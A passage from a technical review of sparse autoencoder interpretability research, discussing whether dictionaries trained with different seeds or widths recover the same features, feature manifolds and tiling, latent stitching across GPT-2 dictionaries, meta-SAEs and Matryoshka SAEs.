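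Training on more data can increase absorption. The average absorption score of the ReLU SAEs on Gemma was 0.098 higher at 500 million activations than at 5 million. Koriagin and colleagues also found that absorption in their dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents increased with the number of unique activations. Longer training may therefore bring a latent closer to its final form while leaving more gaps in what it covers.

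The choice of activations matters as well as their number. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as far apart as possible, automatic explanations scored higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. This method tends to select unusually long activation vectors, so it changes how often each feature appears in the training data.

#### The missing baseline

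All the published match rates compare a smaller run with one 500-million run. None compares two 500-million runs with different seeds, so we don't know the highest achievable match rate. The 50-million run's 28.9% would be far below the rate for two full runs if they shared 90% of their latents, but close to it if they shared 35%. The rise from 2.2% to 28.9% shows that more data brings the latents closer to this reference, but not that the reference is reproducible.

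The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. With independent random starts, matched latents would share an index by chance in at most about one pair in 16,000. A shared start could explain why so many latents had a consistent partner after only 5 million activations, since latents that have changed little still resemble their common starting point. If the runs did share a start, match rates between runs with different seeds could be lower.

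#### When the dictionaries should agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it approach the same latents as the amount of data grows. The theorem has four conditions:

- Both runs have the same architecture, objective and weighting of the data.
- In both samples, the average loss approaches the true average loss for every setting of the weights.
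- Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- All solutions with the lowest true loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

The last two conditions are the doubtful ones. If two seeds still give different dictionaries when data are plentiful, either training isn't reaching the lowest loss or more than one dictionary achieves it. The theorem also doesn't give the amount of data at which the dictionaries should agree.

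### Two runs that differ only in the seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. By the strict matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 30%.

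With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no match in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore held about 103,000 such latents in total, more than three times the width of any one dictionary. The unmatched share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

Agreement between dictionaries fell with greater width or more active latents (*k*) and rose with longer training. The effect of width is hard to isolate because the training budget stayed at 8 billion tokens. Wider dictionaries take more tokens to converge, as the GPT-4 experiments showed, so some of the disagreement between wide dictionaries could come from undertraining. The comparison with Llama is even harder to interpret because it changes both the model and the width.

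Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and trained on a billion tokens. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer.

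With 64 active latents per token, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is not directly comparable to the 42% for Pythia, because the model, layer and width are different, and Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule that also required the encoder directions to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same effect of *k*:

| Active latents per token (*k*) | EV | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
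|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

They suggest that stronger sparsity leaves the autoencoder fewer ways to arrange its latents. An L1 autoencoder with 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but its EV was only 0.833. But better reconstruction doesn't always mean less agreement. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents had the same EV as the TopK SAE with 80, and only 3.8% of its latents were unstable.

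Longer training reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly. By then, these SAEs had trained on about 610,000 tokens per latent, 40 times as many as the widest Gemma Scope SAEs, so undertraining alone probably doesn't explain the remaining unstable latents.

These studies probably overestimate how well two fully independent runs would agree, because all the runs saw the data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed. Similarities between those SAEs could come partly from the seed, so comparing them isn't a good test of whether the latents are reproducible.

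### Low agreement with 256 active latents

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme effect of *k*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each value of *k*, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but only 3.4% at *k* = 256.

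At a *k* of 64, agreement depended heavily on the training budget. Lim and colleagues considered only latents that fired often enough to analyse and had a match either in both other runs or in neither. The share matched in both rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. At a *k* of 256, agreement stayed close to zero throughout.

Dead latents don't seem to fully explain why so few latents were stable at 256. There, 69.3% of the latents were dead, compared with 0.17% at 64 and 1.4% at 128, but only about 16% of the live latents were stable. If dead latents were the whole reason, the live ones should agree about as well as those in the other SAEs.

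Lim and colleagues also tested whether the cut-off of 0.7 was too strict, because decoder directions within a dictionary are less similar to each other at higher *k*. They set a new cut-off for each *k*, based on similarities between random latents. The match rate at *k* = 256 rose to between 12.6% and 15%, still far below the 65.7% to 83.5% at lower *k*. Near-duplicates were rare in all the dictionaries, so they don't explain the difference either.

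The large *k* could still explain both the dead latents and the disagreement between runs. An activation in Pythia-70m has only 512 dimensions, so allowing 256 active latents puts little pressure on the autoencoder to find particular directions. The same *k* might work much better in a larger model. In Pythia-70m, about 2,500 latents per run were alive, but only about 280 of them recurred in both other runs.

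### Spurious latents or different bases

A latent that doesn't reappear in another run may be an accident of the first, in which case a feature count should leave it out. Or it may belong to one of several equally good sets of directions, or bases, for the same part of the activation space. That part of the space is then real, but the choice of latents to describe it is partly arbitrary.

For example, suppose some activations vary in every direction within a plane. One dictionary could cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But every latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as matched.

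Some of the evidence from GPT-2 suggests that unstable latents are spurious, or at least unimportant. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and they more often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations and 11% of those for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the lower firing rate, but removing the unstable ones still affected reconstruction and the model's predictions far less. This doesn't prove that the unstable latents are spurious, because a real feature can have a small average effect.

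Agreement across seeds seems to reflect something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' explanations could still score highly. An inventory based only on explanation scores could therefore include latents from a model that had learned nothing.

The main evidence for different bases is that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. This would be less likely if the unstable latents were unrelated accidents. However, some overlap is expected because the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768.

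Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether a shared subspace could cause such disagreement. They generated 32-dimensional activations from 80 features in general directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism is possible but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

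In a dictionary with many similar directions, a stable latent might match one in another run only because some direction is always nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched latents fired. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Most stable latents therefore seem to be the same latent in each run. The test can't show what unstable latents are, because they have no match to compare.

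Lim and colleagues found that the latents with the closest neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur. They had expected isolated latents to be the most reproducible, since every run would have to find those directions. Closeness to the ten nearest neighbours ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions contain important concepts, which attract many latents in every run. If so, removing every latent with close neighbours to get a cleaner count could remove some of the most reproducible ones.

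Some disagreement may also arise because the dictionary is too narrow for all the model's features, so each run learns a different selection. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with an explanation score of 0.865. The latent it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. If the first latent represents a real feature, the second run missed it. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents tended to have no match in any other run, as one would expect if runs differ in which rare features they learn. But many unmatched latents fired more often than those found in every run, so rarity can't be the only reason latents go unmatched.

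Spurious latents make a feature count too high, while features that only other runs find make it too low. If runs find different bases for the same subspace, the dimension of that subspace may be more meaningful than the number of latents in it. No study has measured how much of the disagreement between runs comes from each of these causes.

Combining runs can make a dictionary more reproducible without solving this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its latents had moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction. The new SAE had 16,384 latents, like the originals, because the researchers again fixed the width in advance.

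## When extra latents subdivide curved features instead of finding new ones

If a feature fills a plane, different training runs can cover it with different latents. A wider dictionary can also cover the plane with more latents without capturing any new features.

A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface in activation space, so no single direction can describe it. The usual example is the days of the week, which lie in calendar order around a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to find such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles when they add days or months.

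Researchers disagree about whether the weekday circle is continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days carry meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the model has something closer to seven separate states arranged in a circle. In that case one latent per day would be enough, whereas a continuous circle could be divided among any number of latents. They caution that weekdays have only seven values, so a property such as colour may behave differently.

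### Why more latents keep lowering the loss

Suppose that a feature's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that *n* latents point in evenly spaced directions. If only one latent may fire at a time, the nearest one has to stand in for every activation in its arc. For an activation at an angle φ from that latent, the best reconstruction leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The average over the circle is

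$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. If two neighbouring latents may fire together, they can reconstruct every point exactly. Extra latents then lower the L1 penalty instead, because each activation lies closer to a latent's direction.

| Latents | Average error, one active | Average L1 cost of an exact reconstruction |
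|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |

Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can reconstruct a circular feature perfectly. Any further latents only make the code sparser, and the same incentive for sparsity splits a "dog" latent into breeds.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circular feature. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens. Each latent fired on its own arc of the circle, which they call tiling. They worry that an SAE could lower its loss by tiling common features more finely instead of learning rare ones.

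### How an ideal dictionary would divide its latents

To study this trade-off, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of how neural networks divide their capacity. Feature *i* occurs with probability $p_i$, and the dictionary gives it $n_i$ latents out of a total of *N*, the width. $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on that feature when it is present, including the sparsity penalty. The best dictionary minimises

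$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits into separate terms like this only if each latent is used for a single feature, its decoder direction lies within that feature's subspace, and the subspaces are at right angles to each other. The paper acknowledges that absorption violates these assumptions and that real features overlap.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent per feature is enough. The best dictionary with *N* latents then covers the *N* most frequent features, so its width equals the number of features it covers. This fits the finding that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered concepts roughly in order of frequency.

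For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A larger α means frequency drops faster from common features to rare ones. A smaller β means extra latents lower the loss on one feature more slowly, so the improvement is spread over many more latents.

At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. Otherwise, moving a latent from one feature to another would help. Adding a latent to feature *i* saves about $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal for all features gives

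$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-g}, \qquad g=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Common features therefore get more latents, and *g* sets how steeply the allocation falls.

### When wider dictionaries fall behind

Let *D* be the rank of the last feature that still gets about one latent. It is also the number of features covered. Since $n_D \approx 1$, feature *i* gets about $(D/i)^g$ latents, and the total is

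$$N \approx D^{\,g}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-g}$$

The result depends on whether this sum keeps growing.

If *g* is below 1, which happens when α < β, the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-g}/(1-g)$. The powers of *D* combine to give $D \approx (1-g)N$, so the number of features covered grows in proportion to the width. The width is still larger than the number of features covered, but by a constant factor. With *g* = 0.75, for example, the dictionary has about four latents per feature at any large width.

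If *g* is above 1, the sum approaches a fixed number however many features there are. Then *N* grows as $D^g$, and

$$D \propto N^{1/g}$$

The number of features covered now grows more slowly than the dictionary's width. With α = 1 and β = 1/3, *g* is 2 ÷ (4/3) = 1.5, so *D* grows as $N^{2/3}$, and a dictionary with eight times as many latents covers only four times as many features.

With these values, the fixed number is about 2.6. A dictionary with 1 million latents would cover roughly 5,300 features, and one with 8 million latents would cover about 21,000. The most common feature would take 38% of all latents, and the ten most common together would take about three quarters.

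A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most frequent feature is a manifold and every other feature needs one latent. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

The total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ when *g* is below 1 and as $N^{-\beta}$ when it is above 1. Both are power laws, so a smooth scaling curve can occur whether extra latents steadily capture new features or endlessly tile old ones.

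### Which case applies to real autoencoders

Michaud and colleagues do not claim to know α or β, because they have only indirect evidence about the true frequencies of a model's features, which determine α, and the true shapes of its manifolds, which determine β.

To estimate α, the paper ranks the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. The paper says this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. But its model defines the exponent as −(1 + α), so the measured exponents would make α about −0.26 and −0.43. That would put *g* below 1 for any positive β.

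The slopes can't settle the question either way, because tiling also flattens the curve. When many latents split a common feature among them, each fires on only some of that feature's tokens. A second estimate derives α from how fast language models' loss falls as the models grow. It gives values from 0.07 to 0.34, but its authors call it highly speculative.

To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was only about 0.05. With β that low, even an α of 0.07 would put *g* above 1, but the harm would be slight because eight times the latents would eventually cover about 7.7 times the features. With an α of 0.34, the same increase in latents would eventually cover about 5.1 times the features.

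When the feature's strength varied as well as its position on the sphere, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along every axis. The paper describes varying strength as more realistic, and this result as probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause a problem in practice.

A likely reason is that a latent in these SAEs compares a weighted sum of the activation with a threshold. A weak activation in the latent's direction can give the same sum as a strong one 60 degrees away, so the latent can't respond to only a narrow arc at every strength. This may not apply to TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latents, because doubling an activation mostly leaves the latents' ranking unchanged. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs but not TopK.

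If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring decoder directions should be almost identical. Few decoder directions in the Gemma Scope SAEs were that close. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE examined closely, all these neighbours were dead. This is good evidence against very fine tiling of circles and other simple curves. It is weaker evidence about surfaces with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can spread out without their directions being nearly identical.

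Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, directly examined known manifolds, including those for days, years, colours and temperature. They trained five types of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off well beyond one latent for each dimension of the space containing the manifold. It would have levelled off at that number if a compact group of latents covered the manifold.

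In the case of years, some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so fired on every tenth year. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of overlapping, partly redundant latents "dilution". Their results show that real SAEs, including TopK ones, use more latents on some manifolds than they need. Which regime applies is still unclear, because the researchers chose the manifolds and did not measure what share of the dictionary such latents take up or whether that share grows with width.

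### Curvature and reconstruction in Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues studied reconstruction error in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. At each layer, they estimated how fast the error falls as the dictionary widens, with 50 latents active per token.

They then measured the shape of the cloud of activations at each layer, without using the SAEs. The two most relevant measures here are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move within the cloud from a typical point. Curvature is how quickly the cloud bends away from a flat approximation with distance from that point.

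Enlarging the dictionary reduced error more slowly in more curved layers. Across three layers of the 2B model, the exponent relating error to dictionary width dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers error by about 15% in the least curved of these layers and about 8% in the most curved. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

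Both curvature and the exponent change gradually with depth, so they could match without being related. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Predictions from dimension and curvature together scored 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The best prediction from depth alone scored −0.29 and 0.18. However, after they fitted a flexible curve for depth to all the layers, dimension and curvature could not predict the remaining variation in the exponents. The results from real models therefore don't fully separate an effect of shape from an effect of depth.

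Zaher and colleagues could estimate the irreducible loss, which they call the floor, at only three layers of each model. The floor was higher where dimension and curvature were higher, a pattern they describe as suggestive. Undertraining of the widest SAEs could distort both the exponents and the floors.

#### The same stopping rule at every width

Zaher and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that removed the differences in training schedule. They generated 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions, 13 of them exactly flat, and varied curvature independently of dimension. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, always with 32 active, and drew new points at every step so that no SAE depended on a small stored set.

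An SAE counted as converged when its error, checked every 500 steps, had improved by less than 1% over four checks in a row or had fallen below 0.001. Training at a given width ended when the SAEs for all the manifolds had converged, or after 20,000 steps.

The main analysis covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. For manifolds with six or fewer dimensions, 32 active latents are enough to represent the first bend of the surface as well as its flat directions.

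| Share of variation explained by | Speed at which error falls with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

The flat manifolds had almost no error. The curved ones still had some, probably because 32 active latents span a flat space of at most 32 dimensions, and the surface bends out of that space. The error at 4,096 latents is only an estimate of the lowest achievable error, since a wider dictionary might reduce it further.

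Each artificial data set in this experiment contains a single manifold, so an SAE with 4,096 latents can still leave some error even though there is no second feature to find. An SAE trained on a language model's activations may likewise leave some error without missing any features, and widening it may reduce that error without finding new ones.

The rest of the evidence concerns only reconstruction. Zaher and colleagues did not examine what any latent responds to, count the features in Gemma or measure how many latents went to each manifold. A curved layer could be hard to reconstruct whether it represents a few elaborate features or many simple ones.

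### Whether to count the pieces or the curve

Dividing a curved feature among several latents may still describe it well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model tracks how many characters are already in the current line. The paper uses a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers.

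Ten of these latents respond to the character count. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Usually about two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between their ranges. The ten latents closely reconstruct the model's average activation for each of the 150 possible counts. These averages form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. The researchers could change where the model broke the line by replacing the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count.

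The latents here mark positions along the curve, like marks on a ruler, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They found similar latents in dictionaries of other sizes, though some split further according to the width of the text. Studying the latents led them to the curve. But they also describe a "complexity tax", because a researcher who has only the latents must follow many small pieces and interactions, while the curve gives one simple account.

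The number of features depends on what counts as one. Character position is one curve, but it spans six dimensions, uses ten latents and distinguishes up to 150 values. The weekdays can likewise be counted as one circle, two dimensions or seven states. A wider dictionary that used twenty latents for character position would add ten latents but no new curve. The extra latents could still be useful if they located the position more precisely.

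Removing near-duplicate latents would not reliably turn a count of latents into a count of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between decoder directions failed to group the latents that belonged to the same manifold for colours, days and temperature. For instance, latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Measures based on which latents fire together worked better, and the researchers used one to recover several known manifolds and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they still consider such grouping unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

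## GPT-2 dictionaries compared across widths

Loss falls steadily as dictionaries get wider, but this doesn't show how many of the extra latents are new. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues investigated this by moving latents from one dictionary into another and measuring the reconstruction error. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 latents to 98,304. All eight had the same sparsity penalty weight, and their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Each was trained on 300 million tokens, so the number of training tokens per latent fell from about 390,000 in the narrowest SAE to about 3,050 in the widest.

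Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken into smaller parts). They asked whether a wide enough SAE finds such a set, as the conjecture of an idealised feature set suggests.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

They call their method stitching. It turns a narrower SAE into a wider one in four steps:

1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one.
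2. If the cosine similarity is below a cut-off, 0.7 for GPT-2, class the latent as new and add it to the narrower SAE.
3. Link each remaining latent to every narrow latent that it resembles above the cut-off.
4. Swap each linked group as a unit, taking out the narrow latents and putting in the wide ones.

The stitched SAE adds up the contributions of the latents from both dictionaries:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i\in \text{narrow}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j\in \text{wide}} z'_j\,\mathbf{d}'_j$$

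The bias **b** is a weighted average of the two SAEs' biases, which are almost identical.

The cut-off approximates a more direct test, which adds one latent at a time and checks whether the error falls. The SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents both have a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a similarity of 0.99. Adding the wider SAE's latent to the narrower SAE would count "with" twice. But the wider SAE also has a latent for "make sure", and the closest directions to it in the narrower SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fires, the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher than elsewhere, while the narrower SAE's is 0.59 higher.

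A simple case shows why the cut-off is near 0.7. Suppose the wide latent contributes exactly the right component **v**, and the narrower SAE already reconstructs the part of **v** that lies along its own latents, which accounts for a share *s* of the squared length. The squared error is then (1 − *s*)‖**v**‖². After the wide latent is added, the stitched SAE's output includes the reconstructed part twice, so the error becomes *s*‖**v**‖². Adding the latent therefore reduces the error only if *s* is below one half. With a single narrow latent at cosine similarity *c* to the wide one, *s* equals *c*², so *c* must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

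So in this simple case, if a latent lowers the error, the narrower SAE captured less than half of its component but didn't necessarily miss it entirely. The cut-off also doesn't account for several latents in the narrower SAE capturing the component together. Four latents at right angles to each other, each with a similarity of 0.4 to **v**, could reconstruct 64% of it. This may be why Leask and colleagues had to lower the cut-off to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

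### How many latents are new

Bussmann and Leask give the full counts for the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries in an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They added each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE.

| Effect of adding the latent | Similarity up to 0.7 ("new") | Similarity above 0.7 ("re-describing") |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
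| Total | 657 | 879 |

The cut-off classes 43% of the latents as new, while 59% are new by their effect on the error. The two criteria agree on 80% of the latents. The cut-off is reliable for the latents it classes as new, 96% of which lower the error. It is much less reliable for those it classes as re-describing, since almost a third of them also lower the error. The post's summary gives the share of new latents as 35%, which doesn't match these counts.

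When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The cut-off would therefore class about 6% of latents as new even without any increase in width, far fewer than the 43% here. (The 94% is higher than the agreement rates between seeds reported earlier, partly because several latents may share one match.)

Adding all 657 new latents lowered the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%, but the full SAE with 1,536 latents has an error 18% lower. The swaps must account for most of the remaining reduction, so the re-describing latents as a group also improve the reconstruction, although most individual swaps made it slightly worse and mainly reduced the number of active latents.

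Wider dictionaries kept adding new latents. Bussmann and Leask collected the new latents from successive dictionaries into one SAE with about 40,000 latents, which is about 41% of the 97,536 latents in the seven dictionaries up to width 49,152. But the wider dictionaries had little training per latent, and a latent that hasn't converged may have no close match for that reason alone.

### Breaking a latent into more general parts

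Some re-describing latents resembled several narrow latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To look for such composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them per direction.

One of the 49,152 latents responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE approximated its direction with six meta-latents:

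$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{Einstein}} \approx a_1\mathbf{m}_{\text{science}} + a_2\mathbf{m}_{\text{famous people}} + a_3\mathbf{m}_{\text{space}} + a_4\mathbf{m}_{\text{German}} + a_5\mathbf{m}_{\text{electricity}} + a_6\mathbf{m}_{\text{capital E}}$$

A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model labelled each meta-latent by looking for what the latents that use it have in common.

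To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in subject would often have been enough to identify the right one.

Across the dictionary, the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have much less in common, so the latents share structure. The remaining 45% may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

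The incentive to combine directions would likely produce shared structure, since texts about Einstein usually involve science too. But the geometry doesn't show which direction is more basic, because two different explanations would allow the same decomposition. The model may build its representation of Einstein from "science" and "German", or it may have separate directions for many scientists that lie close together, with the "science" meta-latent marking the centre of the cluster.

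Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This makes the broad directions more credible as a description of GPT-2, but both methods used few latents, which favours broad directions whether or not they are the model's basic units.

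### Whether a canonical list could still exist

The stitching results show that the narrow dictionaries are incomplete. With a similar number of active latents, the wider dictionaries reconstruct parts of the activations that the narrower ones mostly miss. These results only concern reconstruction, so some of the latents that the wider dictionaries add could still be pieces of a curved feature.

There is also good evidence that many latents in the 49,152-latent dictionary are composites, meaning that their directions are close to sums of a few shared directions. The experiments don't establish that GPT-2 itself stores or uses the parts separately.

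Both findings could hold even if there were a single correct list of features. Leask and colleagues' illustration has three colours and three shapes, so the correct list has six features by construction. An SAE with three latents could not cover all six, so its dictionary would be incomplete. An SAE with nine latents could learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use a single active latent per input, but those latents would be composites.

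The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that widening an ordinary SAE would not be enough to find a complete list of atomic features, even if one existed. This follows if sparsity produces composites of common features before the dictionary has latents for the rare ones, because then no width gives a list that is both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend trying several widths and choosing one for the task. In their tests on eight classification datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset.

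### Training nested dictionaries together

Composites and missing general latents could also be a fault of the training objective, which a different objective might correct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE as if it were several of increasing width. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the full dictionary has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must also reconstruct each activation alone, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up all five errors:

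$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains the five widths, and the last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

The dog and labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "dog" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "labrador" latent comes later. For a labrador, the activation is **p** + **a**, with a squared length of 2. If the "dog" latent doesn't fire because the "labrador" latent represents both parts, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. If the "dog" latent fires, that error falls to 1. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now makes the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions worse.

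In a toy model with a known tree of features, an ordinary SAE showed this absorption but the Matryoshka SAE did not. Bussmann and colleagues saw the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female words that still fired on "Lily".

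For Gemma, they repeated the first-letter tests from the work on absorption. The results with 40 active latents per token were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

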